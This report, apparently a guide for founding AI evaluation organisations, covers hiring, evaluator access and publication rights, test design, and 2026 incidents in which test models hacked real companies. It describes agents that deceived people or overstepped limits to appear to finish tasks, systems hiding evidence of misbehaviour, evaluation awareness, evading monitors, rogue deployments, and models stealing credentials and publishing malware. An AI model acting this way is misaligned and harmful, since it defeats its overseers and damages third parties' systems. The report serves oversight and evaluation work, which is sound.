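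This result doesn't show that university groups train people better than fellowships do, because the groups reached far more people and most of the influences dated from 2020 to 2022, when the specialist programmes were small. The survey also left out everyone who attended a programme and then did something else, so it can't give a success rate. Respondents knew who was asking, which may have affected their answers. The survey is reasonable evidence that early encouragement brings people into the field, but weak evidence about how to turn them into evaluators.

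Secondments, in which one organisation lends staff to another, can quickly give an evaluator scarce experience. METR borrowed Redwood's chief scientist for the Hugging Face investigation, though this did not add anyone to the field. A secondment from a developer to an evaluator would teach the evaluator a lot, but the seconded employee should not assess their own employer or its rivals.

Paid contract work lets both sides find out whether someone is suited to the job. METR, which has hired some of its own contractors, pays applicants for work tests and usually invites them to a trial of about two days. In an older posting, it preferred trials of one to four weeks, which reveal more but exclude many people who already have a job. Bounties, which pay for each weakness found or test written, suit tasks with a clear standard of success. Bounties attract people who already have the skill, and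 an organisation can offer them only for models that outsiders may use.

New organisations can employ people whom existing ones are too busy to take on. The founder who saw too many applicants in 2023 observed that many worried engineers would leave a technology company for a job in AI safety, but would not give up a salary to work alone. He suggested that groups of two to five try working together for six months before committing, and that funders offer up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a first year. That is at most $1.5 million per group, which is cheap even if most of the groups fail. But each group would need an experienced evaluator to learn from, and would have to arrange its own security and administration. I would favour a new organisation that adds a missing speciality, such as chemistry, over another general one.

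Retraining people from commercial security is probably the quickest way to recruit more red-teamers. They already think like attackers, keep secrets and write reports for clients who dislike the findings. METR's 2024 advertisement for research scientists listed cybersecurity, cybercrime and fraud as useful backgrounds. In a three-month course, trainees could first run established tests, then repeat an old assessment without seeing its result, and finally assist on a live one. No one seems to have published how many retrained testers stay in the field, so an organisation running such a course should record where its trainees work two years later.

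### What recruitment costs other safety work

An evaluator that hires an AI safety researcher may only be moving scarce talent around. People disagree about how much METR does this. Someone at METR estimated that only two or three of its employees had full-time technical jobs in AI safety before they joined. A critic recognised about half the people on the staff list as having spent years around the field, and thought they would probably be working on a related project if METR did not exist.

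The two sides counted different groups of people. The critic included students, grant-makers and part-time researchers. This broader count is the better measure of what the field gives up, although it gives little evidence of whether their alternative work would have been more useful. The narrower count better shows how many experienced researchers other groups lost. Both sides agreed that Anthropic had taken far more people from AI safety than METR had.

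Hiring one senior person can still seriously weaken the organisation they leave. METR's staff list in November 2026 included Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist when he joined the Hugging Face investigation. Redwood is small and also tests for loss of control, so the field gains little if one of the two organisations becomes stronger by weakening the other.

A founder can hire fewer people with safety experience by requiring it only for the few posts that need it, such as deciding what to test, and filling the others from software, medicine and security. METR's job advertisements suggest this is possible for much of the engineering. The grant-maker behind the 2023 survey thinks many of the people evaluators now hire would do more good by recruiting and training others. It has an interest in saying so, but an evaluator can get some of that benefit and keep its senior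 staff if each of them trains two people a year.

### Recognising a weak hiring plan

The clearest warning sign is that one or two people hold knowledge that nobody else in the organisation has. If each expert has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, an organisation with one virologist has a 49% chance of losing that person within three years. With two virologists who decide independently, the chance of losing both is 24%, and with three, the chance of losing all of them is 12%. But colleagues often leave together, as the three at Epoch AI did, so the real risk of losing them all is higher. The easiest protection is to have a second person repeat every important judgement while the expert is still there to correct mistakes.

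A staffing plan can also overcount the people available for an assessment. If an organisation bars people from assessing a recent employer, and two members of its six-person team left OpenAI within the past year, only four can work on OpenAI's models. The organisation would find this gap if it applied the rule before making job offers.

Another bad sign is a budget full of research posts with no named person to supervise newcomers, negotiate with developers or control confidential files. Researchers will end up doing these jobs between tests, probably badly. If every post requires experience at a frontier developer, the organisation limits itself to the smallest and most expensive group of candidates and adds to its conflicts of interest. METR listed such experience as a bonus in 2024, which is about the right weight.

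Before promising a developer or government that it can test for a particular danger, an organisation should rehearse the test without help from its leading expert. If the rest of the team can't finish, the organisation needs another expert before it takes on more contracts.

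## Negotiating access and the right to publish

Even a competent team needs a developer's agreement to examine anything the public can't see, and it needs the right to publish what it finds. Developers don't always grant both. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR see far more than outside testers usually see, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What each level of access can show

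When an evaluator investigates whether a model would secretly disable the software that monitors it, the answer the evaluator can give depends on how much internal access the developer allows.

An evaluator using the public interface can send requests and read replies, as any customer can. If the model helps to sabotage a monitor, the evaluator has found a fault. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or have been trained to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply.

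Testing a version without safeguards avoids refusals, so the evaluator can measure the skill itself, but it doesn't show whether the model would use the skill unprompted. The raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers, gives some evidence of that, although it may leave out a motive. METR obtained this text for its four-company study, along with access to each company's most capable internal models.

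Access to a model's internals allows white-box testing, in which researchers study the calculations that produce an answer. Black-box testing covers only inputs and outputs. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) recommends white-box methods because they help explain why a model behaved as it did. By May 2026, Apollo Research (2026) had a more urgent reason in evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Researchers can try to find the internal signal that accompanies recognising a test, suppress it and run the test again. They may miss the signal, so a clean result doesn't rule out deception.

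Developers worry that access to internals will help someone steal the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also want tests that go beyond black-box methods, and they discuss how evaluators could work remotely without putting themselves or the developer's data at risk.

Training records show how a behaviour arose. They include checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the tasks the model practised on, the reward signals it received, and the developer's response to warning signs. An evaluator might learn from these that training had accidentally rewarded the model for getting round a monitor.

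Staff and internal messages can show whether the company follows its own rules. For example, they can reveal that a manager ignored an alert, which no test of a model will. Conversations with staff also lead evaluators to records they didn't know existed. According to Mother Jones, METR thinks researchers studying an unreleased model should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as employees studying similar questions.

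### How long to test, and when

Outside evaluators sometimes get no time before a release, sometimes less than a week, and sometimes more than 20 working days. Longer assessments let them design their own methods and fix faults in a test before they trust its result. If a test takes two days to run and its results take a day to diagnose, four working days allow one complete cycle and 20 allow six. But longer assessments cost both sides more and can delay a launch.

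Most outside testing has taken place just before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas including autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Before such tests begin, the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and an AI agent working on the company's code could already have tampered with the training of its successor. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

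Evaluators who can test only the final model also learn little about how it came to behave well. Suppose a developer notices an early checkpoint deceiving its testers, and then penalises deception whenever a monitor catches it. The model might become honest, or it might become better at avoiding the monitor, and it could pass the final test either way. Evaluators might be able to tell which happened if they could also examine earlier checkpoints and reward records.

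Apollo Research therefore wants third parties to carry out "training-run assessments", or at least to verify what developers claim about their training. Apollo has an interest in this because it plans to do such assessments itself, but the argument does not depend on trusting Apollo. The records may also be unreliable. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

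### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produced them. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge that day, according to Zvi.

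Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes Amodei's proposal and argues that METR could not fulfil it, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This is true of every voluntary arrangement, and it makes the wording of the contract more important.

Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people with knowledge of the private negotiations, reported that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. A contract that Reuters saw already barred an evaluator from publishing confidential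 information without the developer's consent.

By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in talks with some evaluators. The company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's only objection was that their account didn't fit all of its discussions.

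A trade secret can also be the best evidence of danger. For example, details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research would interest both competitors and anyone trying to judge whether that research is getting out of control.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, asking the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

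Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Balesni heard a similar complaint about talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that, according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

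On 9 October, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It declined to describe the breach. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

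Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received any. Either way, an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts will probably say less to the next evaluator, unless the company states in writing what staff may share.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

METR published its own proposals on 14 October, calling for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company, with company-issued computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

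Anthropic's employees may share information with the six members of the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic says that Anthropic worries about architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, but that it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. The team may not share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

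Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides have defined in advance. According to Infobae, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Evaluators in the highest of three tiers have these rights. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate a narrow question with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and need its approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Amodei's phrase "without editorial control" therefore doesn't yet apply to every evaluator at Anthropic.

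Privileged access evidently did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by the company in 2025, it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, asked for more evidence and commented on the redactions. In May 2026, it published an unfavourable review that drew on non-public material (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and METR found that the company's report didn't adequately support this.

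The redaction terms had a harder test on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The study opens by stating that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The stated aim was to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds wider than the narrow categories it had described in October.

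METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. In a case like this, outside experts would be most useful in checking METR's interpretation, but the redactions prevent them from doing so.

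### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

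METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet agreed on its scope. Mother Jones considers Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

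The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR and the three OpenAI agreements with clearer terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Open-ended, under the September pledge | Four months | Long enough to study one training run | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
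| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, with three subjects excluded | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents |
| Choice of interviewees | Employees may talk to the team as to a colleague | OpenAI approves them; Apollo can ask for others | Unclear | OpenAI approves them |
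| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may criticise | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Veto | None | None over findings, but limits on using what employees say | OpenAI says it seeks none over the full text | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

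Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects both OpenAI and readers from gossip and honest mistakes.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

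These limits make one another worse. An employee who wants to report that the company ignored an alarm may keep quiet if OpenAI will learn of the conversation. If the employee speaks anyway, Apollo has to corroborate the story or ask OpenAI to confirm it. Internal messages would often be the best corroboration, but Apollo can't read them.

Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. Balesni recalls watching evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at the company, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly.

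OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to Boise State Public Radio, the company also says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

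Her claim is plausible, since few outsiders have examined a developer's largest training run. But the critics are right that this is not employee-like access, because the assessors could speak only to approved staff and could not read internal messages. The absence of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had offered wider access a month earlier without them. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. Transluce's planned second assessment, with access to more models, will be an early sign of whether OpenAI means to go further.

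### Clauses to ask for

Apollo's terms are a good basis for other evaluators' contracts because they are public and a frontier developer has accepted them. A founder could ask for the following clauses, which keep Apollo's protections and fill some of the gaps. The time limits are suggestions.

1. The contract lists the questions under study. The evaluator may ask to widen the scope and may publish a refusal.
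2. The contract names the models, records and internal channels that the evaluator may see. The developer gives a written reason for anything it withholds, and the report may state that reason.
3. The evaluator may draw its own random samples from the developer's records to check for gaps. According to Reuters, the Hugging Face investigators received a more complete set of transcripts after they had flagged gaps in the data.
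4. The evaluator has at least 20 working days, counted from the day its access works.
5. The evaluator may speak in private to any employee who agrees. Written rules tell employees what they may share, and the developer will not punish anyone who follows them.
6. The report may include what an employee said if the developer confirms it or other evidence supports it. If the developer refuses to confirm it, the report may say so.
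7. The developer may redact only information in listed categories, never because a finding is unfavourable. It has ten working days, after which the evaluator may publish.
8. The report may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and whether the evaluator thinks they were justified.
9. The report sets out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions the evaluator could not assess. The developer has no right to approve it.
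10. Nobody with a financial interest in the developer takes part.
11. The developer may end access early only with 30 days' notice and a written reason. The evaluator may still publish what it has found.

Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to OpenAI's intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cover almost anything of interest, so the right to publish the reason for a refusal is particularly valuable.

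In return, the developer will mostly want confidence that its secrets are safe. Apollo Research follows the principle of least privilege, which means that as few people as practical see sensitive information. METR (2026) describes in more detail the controls a developer might expect. Its staff can log in only with phishing-resistant methods, and for most services only from approved devices. Researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to study, and METR's computers run only approved programs. A new organisation should have such controls working before it starts to negotiate, because Anthropic gives newer partners less access until it has seen that they can protect secrets.

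A founder won't get every clause in a first contract, but should insist on the eighth. It places little burden on an honest developer, and without it readers can't tell a complete report from one that has had its main evidence removed. A new evaluator may also have to let a developer approve its first report, as SecureBio has. If so, the contract should at least allow the evaluator to disclose this and set a date for reviewing the restriction.

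### Legal protection for testers

An evaluator with a contract has the developer's permission to attack its systems. A researcher who tests a public model without a contract may break the terms of service by trying to get round its safeguards, and the company could close the researcher's account or sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring such charges over good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It may not cover AI testers either, since persuading a chatbot to describe a poison isn't obviously research into a security flaw.

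Developers can reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a public promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to sue testers or suspend their accounts. In return, testers would avoid customers' data, do no more than is necessary to prove a fault, report dangerous findings privately, and allow a fixed time for repairs before publishing. Contracted evaluators need the same promise, in case they accidentally go beyond the agreed scope.

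A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If an evaluator's test agent escapes and breaks into somebody else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the developer's promise doesn't bind the victim. It also can't exempt the evaluator from other criminal laws. The evaluator therefore needs good isolation, insurance, and written permission from the owner of every system it intends to attack.

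A court order could also force an evaluator to disclose confidential material. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control". In a case like that, either side might demand an evaluator's notes. The contract should specify who pays for legal advice, how soon the evaluator must tell the developer about a demand, and that obeying a valid court order doesn't breach confidentiality.

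A developer that dislikes a report will rarely need to sue, because it can choose not to invite the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". A notice period in the contract makes it more embarrassing for the developer to exclude an evaluator suddenly, but it can't guarantee that the developer will sign another contract.

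### Testing without showing the questions or the model

Part of the conflict over access arises because each side has good reason to keep secrets. A developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Evaluators keep their questions private because a developer that has seen them could train the model to answer them well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that effective outside testing has to protect both sides' secrets.

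AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 to develop AI auditing, ran a double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with Google, in which Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the weights. One way to run such a test is in a sealed computing environment. Each side encrypts its material before sending it, the model runs on the questions only inside the environment, and only results that both sides have agreed to release come out.

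An earlier demonstration was much more artificial. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the British institute. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), they used GPT-2, a 2019 model, in place of a frontier model, and five rows of a public dataset in place of a confidential biosecurity test. The secure computation took just over a minute. AVERI's test was a clear advance because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a real commercial product, although it is a small model well behind the frontier.

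The collaborators published their method but no score for Gemini, so the public learned only that such a test is possible. Three Google DeepMind researchers, William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum, expect the guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, where the questions themselves may be dangerous or secret.

Evaluators can take a simpler precaution with ordinary question sets. MINT Research notes that MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs its AILuminate safety benchmark privately and keeps reserve questions to replace any that leak. This protects the questions over time, but a developer that hosts the model could still record each one as it arrives.

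A double-blind test suits fixed questions with answers that a program can score. It is much less suitable for red teaming, in which a person reads each reply before choosing the next attack, because the replies may contain what the seal is supposed to protect. The evaluator also needs proof that the sealed model is the one the developer uses. The method doesn't give access to training records or internal messages, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a company ignored a warning still has to negotiate for them.

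## Building the tests and running them safely

Once a developer grants access, the evaluator has to turn a general worry, such as AI agents escaping human control, into questions a small team can answer in a few weeks. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is a useful example because METR assessed four companies at once and explained how.

### From a worry to a set of tests

An assessment starts with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause the harm and the steps involved. Without one, nobody can translate a test score into a level of risk, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AISI. The threat model also determines details of the test. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should resemble what such a person would type. Because a model weak in one branch of hacking may be strong in another, the tests should cover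 every step where the model could help.

METR's threat model was a rogue deployment, in which agents run inside a company without permission. It divided this threat into means, motive and opportunity, and used different evidence for each. The findings cover agents in use between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

| Part | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, companies' accounts of how they use agents | Where progress was cheap to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. |
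| Motive: would they try? | Incidents that companies reported, cheating in METR's own tests, the incentives that training creates | Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no extreme attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
| Opportunity: could they succeed? | Companies' information about their monitoring, tests of models without written reasoning, a red-team exercise | Monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR also found weaknesses in it. |

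METR gave little weight to benchmarks that measure how often a model misbehaves, or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. This seems right for a question about real companies, since a staged demonstration can prove that a behaviour is possible but is weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary work.

An evaluator with less time can test in stages. In AISI's early scheme, automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. A worrying or surprising result leads to another week or two of manual work, with some expert red teaming. A large jump in ability can justify several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps a trial with human participants. The automated tests could miss something, and then nobody would order the later stages. AISI did not know how often this would happen. An evaluator could find out by sending a random tenth of its reassuring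 results to the next stage.

### Measuring what the model can do

During elicitation, evaluators adjust a model's instructions, tools and reasoning time, and sometimes train it further or try to get past its safeguards. If they tune these adjustments on the questions that produce the final score, the score will be too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that ten governments' institutes completed in July 2026, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the questions for the final score until tuning is over.

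This takes more questions than a founder might expect. Suppose a test has 100 questions and keeps 25 for the final score. If the model gets about half of them right, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.20

The true figure could therefore be up to 20 percentage points higher or lower, which is too imprecise to show whether a new model is better than the last. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of tuning questions matters more. A team with 400 questions could tune on 100 and score on the other 300, which cuts the margin to about six points.

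A score also needs a human baseline. If a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, readers need to know whether virologists answer 40% or 90%. AISI points out that the evaluator has to decide how expert the participants should be, how long they get, whether they may search the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. If participants don't try hard, the baseline will be too low and the model will look better than it is.

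Marking is easy when a program can check the result, such as whether an agent retrieved a hidden string. For open-ended answers, experts write a marking scheme and another AI model usually applies it. The network wants evaluators to compare a representative sample of these marks with marks given by humans. It also warns that automated marking can tempt evaluators to measure whatever a machine can mark easily.

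### Reading the transcripts and writing the report

A model may fail a test because it misread the instructions or because the provider was running a degraded copy, or pass because it found the answers in a file left in the test environment. Evaluators find these problems by reading the transcripts, starting with failed and odd runs. METR found cheating among apparently successful runs on its longer tasks and used it as evidence of motive.

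METR then prepared a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself could be published, and METR wrote the public report from what remained. According to METR, the companies had no right to approve that report or its conclusions. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response.

Agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but METR concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. That conclusion depends heavily on the agents being weak at stealth and strategy, and on their need to write out their reasoning when a task is hard. Either could change with a new generation of models, so METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly and tentatively planned another for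 late 2026.

The arrangement protected METR's conclusions better than it protected the supporting evidence. Companies removed some interesting supporting details, and METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to the risk. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so the report is little help in judging which has the best safeguards.

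### Why the tests have to exist before the model

METR's main suite has reached the limit of what it can measure, because only five of its 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. Once a model can do most of the other tasks, its estimated time horizon depends largely on those five, and one extra success raises its success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

Longer tasks take a long time to prepare. If an evaluator wants 20 new tasks of 40 hours each, with three skilled people attempting each one as a baseline, the attempts would take 20 × 3 × 40 = 2,400 hours. That is more than a year of work for one person, and writing the tasks takes additional time. For one kind of work, METR and Epoch AI have extended the range of task lengths they can test with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents can already complete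 some of its tasks that would take people weeks.

Trials with human participants are slower still. Between June and August 2025, a randomised laboratory trial tested whether AI helped 153 novices. The results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it quadruples in the eight months between the start of such a trial and its publication. The trial was still worth running because it gives later trials a baseline, but it couldn't show how much the models of February 2026 would help. A standing laboratory with an approved protocol and a list of willing participants could start the next trial within weeks of getting a new model.

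Commercial timetables allow even less time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the typical turnaround for its cyber evaluations as 48 to 72 hours, in which it runs thousands of simulations on at least two models. Nobody can invent a test, find its faults and collect human baselines in three days. The international network recommends preregistration, here meaning that the team reviews and approves its experiments, and even a draft of the report, before it starts work on the model. A new organisation should also run the whole assessment on an older model first.

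### Shared tools and guides

A new team doesn't have to write all its own software. Inspect, AISI's free framework, sends tasks to a model, gives it tools, handles errors and records the results. Other options include Singapore's Moonshot and METR's Hawk. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also mentions the institute's new Engineering Playbook.

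Shared software makes it easier for one team to repeat another's work, provided the first team keeps good records. The network asks evaluators to log the model's attempts and the AI marker's decisions in full, and to record the model version, provider, settings and exact code version. It also advises starting with small runs, since a fault that appears in ten transcripts is much easier to fix than one that appears in 10,000.

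The July guide is good on these basics but covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, trials with human participants and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. An organisation concerned with catastrophic risk will need most of these, so the guide is better as training for new staff than as a manual for the whole job. The network plans to work on guidance for testing agents next.

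France's institute has published advice for evaluators with little money or time. They should first decide whose decision the work will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only where they find something. By that standard, a small team should drop any test whose result wouldn't change what anyone does.

### How much of the work AI can do

AI models already mark answers, improve prompts and search transcripts, and some jobs are now impossible without them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to search its records for tests in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. It used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, involving six runs (Anthropic, 2026).

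If people had instead read a random 1% of the transcripts, their chance of seeing at least one of the six runs would have been 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%.

However, the automated search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious. At five minutes each, people would need about 767,000 hours, or nearly 400 working years, to read those 9.2 million.

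AI reviewers can also accept a model's reasoning too readily. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the incidents and found that one type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was happening. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same problem with their analysis agents.

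Evaluators can measure how often a scanner misses incidents by planting known ones among the transcripts. If it finds all 30 planted incidents, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The planted incidents should include some in which the model gives a plausible excuse.

Red teaming is easiest to automate when success is obvious. Anthropic wants outside testers to have the model under test try to escape from its sandbox, the sealed computing environment where it will work, before the real evaluation begins (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A model can make hundreds of attempts, and a person can easily confirm whether one succeeded. AI could also repeat attacks designed by human experts, since AISI's experts usually had time to try each scenario only once.

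Human labour remains the bottleneck in deciding what to attack, interviewing staff, running a laboratory and judging whether a strange result matters. METR found AI agents weak at strategic judgement and at anticipating adversaries, both of which a red-teamer needs. Founders should therefore expect AI to multiply the number of tests each person can run, and allocate more of their staff's time to checking the results.

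### Tests that reached real companies

A test of hacking skill needs a model that can attack computers, usually one without the safeguards that would stop it. In 2026, several of these tests reached computers that belonged to someone else.

Anthropic found its first three cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests built by Irregular in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

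One fictional company had the same name as a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it then used. In a third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

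Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July and started contacting the victims. The two victims it could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The same faults at Irregular affected three other developers. The software blogger Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a model exploited a real website whose domain matched that of a fictional target. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company, but did not confirm a press report that the model had also altered the company's internal systems. Google's cases dated from May but became public only in September. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Gemini guessed a password at one company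 and used credentials from public repositories to enter two others' systems.

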